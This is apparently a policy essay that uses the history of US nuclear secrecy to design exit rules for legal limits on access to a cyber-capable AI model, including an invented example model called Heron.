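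| II | Science and technology of great value to research or peaceful power, but also useful for bombs | Depends on how likely and how near war seems |
| III | Information of immediate military use, including the number of bombs | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic warfare |

The committee did not believe that hiding scientific information could make America safer in the long term. It accepted that there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that such control would "weaken us disastrously" perhaps twenty years later by slowing scientific progress. In August 1946, the four senior reviewers who applied the policy went further, writing that keeping facts of nature secret even for a year or two was bad for the country.

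The Tolman Committee's report became the foundation of later policy on releasing nuclear information, according to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*. Its conditions for Classes II and III were vague, because the committee did not say how unlikely war had to be or what would count as a real reduction in the threat. Reviewers had released only about 500 documents by the end of 1946. The committee's reports stayed classified until the 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tolman Reports on Declassification Now Online*.

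### How Congress made secrecy the default

The first bill on atomic energy after the war would have let a new commission write its own secrecy rules. Many scientists feared that the commission would keep extending them, and successfully lobbied against the bill (Wellerstein, 2022, *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?*). Senator Brien McMahon's replacement bill at first contained almost no secrecy provisions. In early 1946, Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and McMahon's committee replaced a section on the "dissemination" of information with one on its "control".

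The final Atomic Energy Act created a category called "restricted data". It covered "all data" about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the Atomic Energy Commission decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

Most government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them. Restricted data needs no such decision, so people call it "born secret" or "born classified". If someone with no government connection works out a bomb design at home, the Act already forbids that person from sharing it.

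McMahon meant this arrangement to restrain officials, because the Commission could remove information from the category but never add to it. In practice, it also made release difficult, since five commissioners had to approve any release and almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little. The Commission's second director of classification said it was hard to conclude that releasing something would do no harm. Like the permanent laws Gersen describes, the restriction stayed in place unless someone acted to lift it.

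### The milestone that Congress bypassed

Section 10 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* barred the United States from exchanging information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy. The ban would last until Congress declared by joint resolution that there were "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against destructive uses. The Act's stated purposes included sharing this information on a reciprocal basis as soon as such safeguards could be devised.

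This milestone clause had a condition, a named judge and a clear default, which none of the AI limits of 2026 had. But Congress did not say how to measure whether safeguards were effective, and set no date for reconsidering the ban. The clause also covered only industrial information, so even if Congress had made the declaration, bomb designs would have remained secret under the separate test for releasing restricted data.

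Reaching the milestone required an agreement with the Soviet Union. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy on terms the Soviet government would not accept, and rejected a Soviet proposal to ban atomic weapons. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, describes the resulting stalemate, which ended the prospect of international control within a few years.

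Congress never made the declaration, but American officials soon wanted to share information anyway. They discussed an exchange with Britain and Canada in December 1947, although some people in Congress and on the Commission thought the Act probably prohibited it. In October 1951, *Public Law 235* amended the Act to let some restricted data go to other nations. The president could now share information about reactors and the production of nuclear material after deciding in writing that this would not endanger American security.

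The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 relaxed secrecy much further. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, another chapter of Quist's history, gives two main reasons. American companies wanted to build commercial power reactors, and President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, announced in December 1953, offered nuclear technology to friendly countries. Congress had assumed in 1946 that helping a country build reactors would help it build bombs. It accepted that risk in 1954 and relied on safeguards to stop countries from diverting material to weapons, although the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, was not founded until 1957.

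Congress kept a version of the milestone, and it is still in force. The U.S. Code bars the government from exchanging restricted data with other nations until effective international safeguards exist, but another section lets the president authorise sharing data on civilian reactors, the production of nuclear material and other peaceful uses. This exception covers most of what Congress originally banned, so officials can share that information before the safeguards exist.

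The 1954 Act also made it easier to release information to the public. The Commission could now do so if publication posed no "undue risk", and it had to keep restricted data under continuous review.

### What came out and what stayed secret

In 1955 and 1956, reviewers examined 30,773 secret reports that might help companies develop nuclear power. They fully released 10,916 and moved another 8,574 to a lower level of secrecy. In the mid-1990s, the Energy Department, which had inherited the Commission's role, estimated how much it had released in each field.

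| Field | Estimated share released | By |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 100% | 1953 |
| Civilian nuclear power | 100% | 1959 |
| Separating uranium isotopes | About 50% | 1989 |
| Nuclear weapons technology | About 50% | 1993 |

Civilian information can also help someone make a bomb. By 1960, the Commission had released nearly everything about isolating and handling plutonium because the power industry wanted it, but weapons programmes need the same chemistry. Some of the released data helped weapons programmes more than officials had expected, and India's nuclear test in 1974 added to their concern. In 1981, Congress let the Energy Department control some information that it had already declassified. The department later asked to return weapons-design information to stricter protection after having moved it to a less protected category, according to *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify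 Some Info as "Restricted Data"*. The U.S. Code now allows this.

Gas centrifuges caused a longer dispute. They spin uranium gas to separate the isotope needed for reactor fuel and bombs, and a centrifuge plant is relatively cheap and easy to hide. In 1960, the United States coordinated its secrecy rules for centrifuges with Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. Later that decade, four American companies stopped their private centrifuge research at the Commission's request. But the three European countries wanted to sell enriched uranium. In 1974 they loosened their rules for some centrifuge information, and in 1978 the United States did the same to make its own plant in Ohio cheaper to build.

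The remaining secrecy did not stop the technology from spreading. In the mid-1970s, the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for weapons.

### The Progressive case

The US government has gone to court only once to stop a private person from publishing restricted data. In 1979, *The Progressive* magazine planned to print an article by the activist Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government obtained a preliminary injunction, but its case soon weakened. Morland's lawyers showed that he had pieced the design together from unclassified sources, and officials accidentally released more secrets during the proceedings. Officials also struggled to show that a drawing of a general concept would lead to any particular harm.

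The appeals judges seemed inclined to think the born-secret rule might be unconstitutional, according to Wellerstein. Before they ruled, another publication printed essentially the same information and the government dropped the case. The magazine ran the article that November. By trying to suppress the article, the government had suggested that Morland's account was right.

The case left the law unsettled, and the Energy Department has generally avoided testing it again. Officials have mostly used the born-secret rule to persuade scientists, journalists and companies to keep quiet. Prosecutors used the older Espionage Act against atomic spies such as Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

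### The Openness Initiative and the re-review

The end of the Cold War gave the government its best opportunity to reconsider nuclear secrecy. In December 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began an Openness Initiative with what she called the largest release of information in the department's history. About 50 specialists then reviewed the department's secrecy rules. Their final report, dated January 1997, recommended stronger protection for 137 especially sensitive topics. It also recommended that the energy secretary decide what counts as restricted data, replacing the "born secret" rule, under which such information is secret from the moment it is created. Only Congress could abolish that rule, and it has not done so.

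A separate order by President Clinton caused more trouble by requiring government agencies, from October 1995, to declassify historically valuable documents once they were 25 years old, unless an exemption applied. The order did not cover restricted data because Congress defined that category, and the procedure for releasing it, in a statute, which a president cannot change by executive order. The rules for most other secrets come from executive orders, so presidents can change them.

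Nuclear secrets nevertheless turned up in other agencies' files. To meet the deadline, some agencies released whole series of documents after checking only a sample, and overlooked pages clearly marked as restricted data. In October 1998, Congress required a page-by-page review of such records unless they were "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear secrets.

The Energy Department then re-examined 948,000 pages that other agencies had already released. On 14,890 of them (1.6%), it found restricted data or related information about the military use of nuclear weapons. Later audits of about 184 million publicly available pages found 654 documents that agencies should have withheld. Quist reports few problems with the department's own large reviews under the Openness Initiative, so the mistakes are stronger evidence against rushed bulk release than against careful release.

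### Why the secrecy lasted

Information came out fastest where an organised group wanted it, partly because restricted data stays secret unless someone acts to release it. Reactor companies knew what they needed and could lobby for it, while historians and local residents could hardly ask for documents they did not know existed.

Reviewing documents also takes a lot of labour, and rushing it leads to mistakes. In early 1973, about 25 reviewers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days, or about 470 documents per reviewer per day, roughly one a minute. The wider programme released about 1.46 million documents between 1971 and 1978. The Energy Department later estimated that 1 to 3% of those decisions were wrong, which means that between 15,000 and 44,000 documents should have stayed secret. Careful reading is slow, though. At one page a minute, one person would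 need about 1,700 working years to read 184 million pages.

Officials have more reason to fear releasing too much than too little. In 1978, a member of the public found a report containing important weapons-design secrets on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. A Senate subcommittee demanded an audit after a second discovery, and the department put all the programme's released documents back under protection until it could recheck them. In the 1990s, critics used a congressional report on Chinese espionage to accuse Clinton of being lax about secrets.

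The harm from withholding information is harder to see. In 1947 and 1948, Commission officials kept secret the records of radiation experiments on people, partly to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment. A federal advisory committee described this in 1995.

Shapin also blames the self-interest of the secrecy bureaucracy, which he calls "a paragon of perpetuity". Wellerstein writes in his book *Restricted Data* that by the mid-1960s it had become difficult to imagine American government without this secrecy. This resembles Higgs's account of agencies that outlive emergencies. But people within the system often wanted less secrecy. In late 1969 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, set up a task force, which thought the government could cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90%. In 1992 the Energy Department's own staff called for a full review.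 Institutional interest may have slowed such reforms.

### Whether the danger justified it

Lasting secrecy would be reasonable if the danger never went away, although all of these explanations make it look like a failure. No country has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, and a city's vulnerability can't be patched like a software flaw. A bomb design from 1945 may be obsolete for the United States, but it could still help a government or terrorist group build its first weapon. The 1997 review group gave this reason for keeping some obsolete information secret.

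If danger were the main reason for secrecy, officials would have released what was harmless and kept what helps people make bombs. The department estimated that it had released all the basic science by 1953 but only half the weapons technology forty years later, which roughly fits this pattern. The Tolman Committee had also never promised to release Class III information by a set date. It wanted to wait for a real reduction in the threat of atomic warfare, and the Soviet Union's growing arsenal increased that threat for decades.

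Officials did not base their decisions on the danger alone. They withheld records of radiation experiments, which would not have helped anyone build a bomb. Much of the 90% that the task force thought the government could release presumably would not have helped either. Officials also released information about plutonium chemistry, which does help bomb-makers, because industry wanted it.

The lasting danger is a good reason to keep detailed weapons designs and some enrichment methods secret. Secrecy by default, the cost of review and the fear of blame better explain why officials withheld so much else. In 1995, a National Research Council committee recommended strict security around a few narrow areas and less secrecy elsewhere. The attacker's advantage from weapons designs has not faded, so their secrecy is easier to defend as a permanent restriction than as a temporary one that failed to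 end.

### What secrecy achieved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Some scientists had expected other countries to need about five years. Soviet scientists had help from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project who gave them a lot of design information. How much longer better secrecy could have delayed the Soviet bomb depends on how much time Fuchs saved them. Shapin thinks they would have succeeded almost as quickly without him, and that both the Soviet Union and China were more than capable of building a bomb without spies.

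Secrecy also could not protect the most useful fact, which was that the bomb worked. Groves told Congress in October 1945 that this was the big secret, and the explosion over Hiroshima had revealed it to everyone. Other countries could then invest in a bomb knowing it was possible.

The best evidence that nuclear secrecy delayed a rival comes from before the Manhattan Project. In 1940, American physicists withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. If they had read the American result, they might have corrected their mistake. The physicists were hiding one crucial fact from one enemy for a few years, which is far easier than keeping a whole field secret indefinitely.

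Secrecy also hindered the American side. The physicist Leo Szilard had led the effort to withhold the early papers, but he objected when officials stopped scientists on the same project from talking to each other. He told the Senate in December 1945 that these restrictions had delayed the discovery that uranium bombs were practical. Without that delay, he thought, the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. Nobody can test that claim, but it concerns the same problem as premise 3, that a restriction may delay the people it is supposed to help.

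The 1997 review group concluded that secrecy may delay a country's first nuclear weapon but cannot prevent it, and that secrecy adds much more cost and time to advanced designs. Wellerstein thinks that treaties, diplomacy and export controls on specialised equipment did more than secrecy to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. This is plausible because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and knowing how to make them is only a small part of the work.

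In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) call the Atomic Energy Act a ready precedent for classifying sensitive AI research. They note that there are no public reports of a terrorist or other non-state group having a nuclear weapon, and suggest that the secrecy rules may have indirectly helped prevent this. But those rules always operated alongside controls on scarce nuclear material. Mark and Scher compare advanced chips to that material, but as Toner pointed out, reaching a given level of AI capability takes fewer chips each year.

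They also expect a rule that stops researchers from publishing to be hard to defend in court, because it would be a prior restraint on speech, which American courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It struggled to show this even for the hydrogen bomb, and no appeals court has ruled on whether information can be born secret.

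## Designing a limit on AI access that ends

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 tied a restriction to a milestone but set no date for reconsidering it if the milestone never came. Designers of a limit on access to an AI model can avoid that gap. The main choices for ending the limit are a fixed date, a defensive milestone, or both. Each choice lowers the risk of one mistake but raises the risk of another.

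### Comparing exit rules

With a fixed expiry date, defenders know how long they have, excluded firms know when they can buy the model, and anyone who wants to extend the limit has to act. But someone must choose the date before knowing how fast the repairs will go, so the limit may end while many hospitals are still exposed.

A defensive milestone responds to actual progress. However, defenders may never reach it, and whoever certifies it may redefine it along the way.

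A limit can combine an expiry date with a defensive milestone, ending on the date or sooner if defenders reach the milestone. A public body can extend the limit only by a recorded vote on published evidence, for a short period and a limited number of times. For example, the limit could last six months, with extensions bringing the total to at most twelve.

| When defences are ready | Limit with a fixed date ends | Limit with only a milestone ends | Combined limit ends |
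|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | Month 6, three months late | Month 3 | Month 3 |
| Month 6 | Month 6 | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Month 9 | Month 6, three months early | Month 9 | Month 9, after a vote |
| Month 12 | Month 6, six months early | Month 12 | Month 12, after a vote |
| Never | Month 6 | Never | Month 12 at the latest |

The combination works well here only if the voters judge correctly. If they always extend the limit, it becomes a twelve-month limit that can end early, and if they never extend it, it can end too soon. Congress is a poor choice for deciding on extensions of a few months, since Section 702 lapsed amid disputes over an appointment and an election bill. A small commission could act faster, but firms could lobby its few members more easily. Publishing a list of unpatched hospitals as evidence would help attackers, so the commission could publish totals and keep the names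 confidential.

### Opening access in stages

Deciding whether to end the limit is hardest when it is unclear whether defences are ready. Nobody can recall published weights, which is a reason to extend the limit when in doubt. But each extension gives the approved firms and officials more time to entrench their position.

Opening access in stages eases this conflict. The developer first admits more vetted users, then offers the public a hosted model with safeguards, and publishes the weights last, if at all. The developer can withdraw a hosted model if it turns out to be too dangerous.

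Suppose there is a 10% chance that defences are still weak, and three more months would fix them. If they are weak, publishing the weights now would cause $1 billion of damage, while opening a hosted model would cause $100 million before the developer shut it down. Keeping the limit for three months would cost $30 million in lost use and entrenched advantage. Opening hosted access now would avoid $25 million of that cost.

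| Decision now | Expected damage | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | $100 million | None | $100 million |
| Keep the limit for three months | None | $30 million | $30 million |
| Open hosted access now and publish the weights in three months | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million |

With these numbers, the loss from staging is half the loss from keeping the whole limit. Staging also lets people see how attackers use the hosted model before anyone decides whether to release the weights.

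The conflict returns at the last stage, which is still irreversible. Until then, the developer sets the price, sees users' requests and can cut users off. A company that needs to keep an investigation on its own computers, as Hugging Face did, still has to use a weaker open model. When a legal limit ends, the developer is allowed to publish the weights but doesn't have to. If it keeps them private, it still controls access.

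### Matching access to a model's capability

The 2025 guide *Asymmetry by Design* gives developers three approaches, which become stricter as a model's hacking skill increases.

| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities | Everyone, or chosen defenders with help such as financial incentives |
| Manage access | Medium-risk capabilities | Different groups of users, with different safeguards |
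| Deny by default | The highest-risk capabilities | A few defenders, after strict vetting and under constant monitoring |

In its example of managed access, operating system makers get the model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers can use the model to write a demonstration exploit, but not to plan an attack on a particular target. Everyone else gets a version that blocks dual-use hacking work.

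The guide suggests choosing an approach by rating the model's skill from 0 (none) to 6 (equal to a well-resourced state). The model's overall rating is its highest in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5.

This is a sensible way to decide when to start a limit but a poor way to decide when to end it, because the rating does not fall as defences improve. The guide suggests admitting more defenders as they fix existing flaws, and considering active promotion once open models match the capability. But it gives no date or threshold for admitting more defenders, and when open models catch up depends on what rivals release.

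### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration wrote that second condition into the AI diffusion rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The rule did not restrict foreign customers' use of hosted models, unlike the export directive that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026.

The rule exempted all published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if the closed model was above the training threshold. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), published by BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, confirms this second exemption. The rule's official text justifies it on the grounds that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download.

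This exemption would have loosened the limit without a vote or an amendment. Suppose a closed model scores 70 on the government's tests and the best open model scores 60. The closed model needs an export licence until someone publishes an open model that scores 75.

The exemption would have been harder to apply in practice. The AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) and the Energy Department would have had to decide which model was more powerful, but models can have different strengths. There is also little published evidence on open models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all the evaluation standards it proposed, so officials would often have had to run their own tests.

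The exemption also did not depend on the state of defences. It would have ended the limit because attackers had a substitute, perhaps when defenders most needed help. And it let whichever company released the best open model, possibly a foreign one, decide when the limit ended. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the wider exclusion of published weights for leaving most open-source development outside the controls.

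The training threshold could also have loosened the limit by accident. If algorithms improved as fast as they once did in image recognition, a capability that needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 4 × 10²⁵ a year later. The rule would then not cover new closed models with that capability, even if no open model matched them. Officials could have lowered the threshold, but the law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), expected them to raise it over time.

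For chips, the rule set out a schedule of increases in advance. The limit on how much computing power an approved foreign company could install in any one country would have risen eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. The schedule was meant to keep those companies about 12 months behind the largest American clusters.

None of these provisions was tested in practice, because the Trump administration began rescinding the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, officials planned a replacement but gave no timetable.

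### What recent federal proposals say about ending restrictions

Federal proposals from 2026 deal mostly with how to start restrictions. Neither the June executive order nor the draft Great American AI Act has a rule for ending a limit on who can use a model.

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law comes closest to a limit that ends automatically. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that CAISI would have to evaluate each advanced model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, so the delay could never become permanent. But an agency too understaffed to meet its deadlines would provide little protection. Anthropic's proposal would instead let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests. A developer could presumably fix its model and try again, but the tests would not measure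 defences.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for prohibiting, restricting or pausing a model's release. The minimum conditions it lists in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* don't include a procedure for lifting the restriction.

Park reports in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* that the administration's unpublished testing framework leaves out open-weight models. Without something like the 2025 exemption, officials could keep delaying a closed model even after anyone could download an equally capable open one.

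### Who certifies the milestone

The developer knows its model best but has money at stake. Intelligence agencies have relevant expertise, but outsiders could not check their verdict if it rested on a classified test like the one in the White House order. Private auditors could publish their work, but they may be lenient with a developer that chooses and pays them.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that California and New York removed mandatory outside evaluation from their AI bills before they became law, while Illinois kept it. Khan suggests that with only about five leading developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch. ARI would also have the government do the assessments at first, then let approved private firms take over.

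The diffusion rule would have given accredited private firms the narrower job of checking the security of approved data centres every year against an existing federal standard. No comparable standard exists for deciding whether defences have caught up with an AI model.

Dividing the work among several agencies would make the decision to extend a limit harder to manipulate. CAISI could run the restricted model against repaired software, regulators could collect patching times from hospitals and utilities, and a separate commission could vote on the extension. This would be slower than leaving everything to one agency, and the agencies might blame each other for delays.

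The law should also specify what happens if the certifier is late. For hosted access, the default could be release, as in OpenAI's blueprint, because the developer can still withdraw the model later. For weights, the limit could continue until the final date.

### Who pays, and who gains from delay

The milestone may never be reached if nobody pays for repairs. The June order directed officials to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. It also required them to check whether existing grant programmes had money to spare for developing AI tools that detect flaws.

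Finding and fixing flaws may cost less than installing the fixes. Repairing 1,000 serious flaws would cost $6 million if each took 40 hours at $150 an hour. If 5,000 hospitals then needed $100,000 each to update their systems, that would cost another $500 million. Developers could reasonably pay for the repairs, but public money would probably have to cover much of the installation.

A levy could also discourage delay. Suppose a developer earns an extra $20 million a month from exclusive access. If it has to pay $25 million into a repair fund for each month the limit continues, prolonging the limit loses it $5 million a month. But the developer then has a reason to end the limit too soon, so it should have no say in the certification. The levy also has to stay above the profit from exclusivity, which outsiders may find hard to estimate.

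Approved partners can also cause delay, for example by leaving their own flaws unfixed. They could lose access if they do not repair confirmed serious flaws within 90 days. The certifier should finalize the list of programs before the limit starts. Excluded firms could have the right to demand a new test every three months, though each test would take up testers' time.

### An invented limit on a model called Heron

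Suppose a developer builds Heron, a model that can find and exploit flaws that no public model can. A law sets the following schedule.

| Date | Who gets access |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 50 organisations that maintain widely used software |
| 24 May 2027 | Any security team that meets published rules, with emergency approval within a day |
| 16 August 2027 | The public, through a hosted model that refuses to write attacks |
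| 28 February 2028 | No legal limit, so the developer may remove the safeguards or publish the weights |

The whole limit ends early if defenders pass three tests:

- Heron searches 200 repaired programs again, with the same computing power as before, and finds no more than 5% as many serious flaws as it did the first time.
- In a random sample of internet-facing machines, 90% run the patched software within 30 days of its release.
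- The slowest tenth of hospitals and utilities, which must report their patching times, also install urgent patches within 30 days.

A five-member commission can extend the final date by 12 weeks, at most twice, if four members vote for it and publish their reasons. The limit therefore ends by 14 August 2028 unless Congress passes a new law.

In the first case, defences improve on time. Heron initially finds 1,000 serious flaws in the 200 programs. A repeat search in July finds 120, which is too many, but the hosted model still opens to the public on 16 August because that step has its own date. In November, Heron finds 40. By then, 92% of sampled machines are patched within 30 days, and the slowest tenth of hospitals and utilities take 27 days. CAISI certifies the results and the limit ends on 29 November, 13 weeks early. Organisations outside the samples may still be exposed if the developer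 now publishes the weights.

In the second case, a rival publishes the weights of a comparable model on 7 June 2027, when defenders have repaired only 400 of the 1,000 flaws. The law needs a rule for this, or Heron will stay restricted while attackers use the rival's model. CAISI takes two weeks to confirm that the new model succeeds at least 90% as often as Heron on a fixed set of attacks. The hosted version of Heron then opens to everyone on 21 June, eight weeks early, and security teams can get the full version immediately. The rest of the limit ends four weeks later unless the commission finds that it still holds back many attackers, perhaps because few can afford the hardware to run the new model. In that case, the commission can keep the limit until the original final date.

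This resembles the diffusion rule's exemption but adds a check on whether the substitute is within reach of ordinary criminals. The check's drawback is that some defenders wait while skilled attackers already have the rival's model. The repair fund also has to continue after the limit ends, because 600 serious flaws remain.

In the third case, the same developer finishes Heron 2 on 13 September 2027, and it can break into networks that Heron could not. Heron 2 gets its own limit because it has passed a published test for a new dangerous ability. Heron's dates stay the same, and the certifier keeps using Heron for the original milestone. If the certifier switched to the stronger model, each new release would make that milestone harder to reach.

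The hosted version of Heron 2 opens to the public on 28 February 2028, the day Heron's limit ends. The limit on Heron 2 ends on 11 September 2028. At least one limit is therefore in force for 80 consecutive weeks, but the public eventually gets each model. Maintainers have two sets of flaws to repair, so they may miss Heron's milestone, and the commission may face more pressure to extend the limit. If a third model arrives before September, the dates will still prevent a permanent ban on any one model, but they cannot ensure a period without limits.
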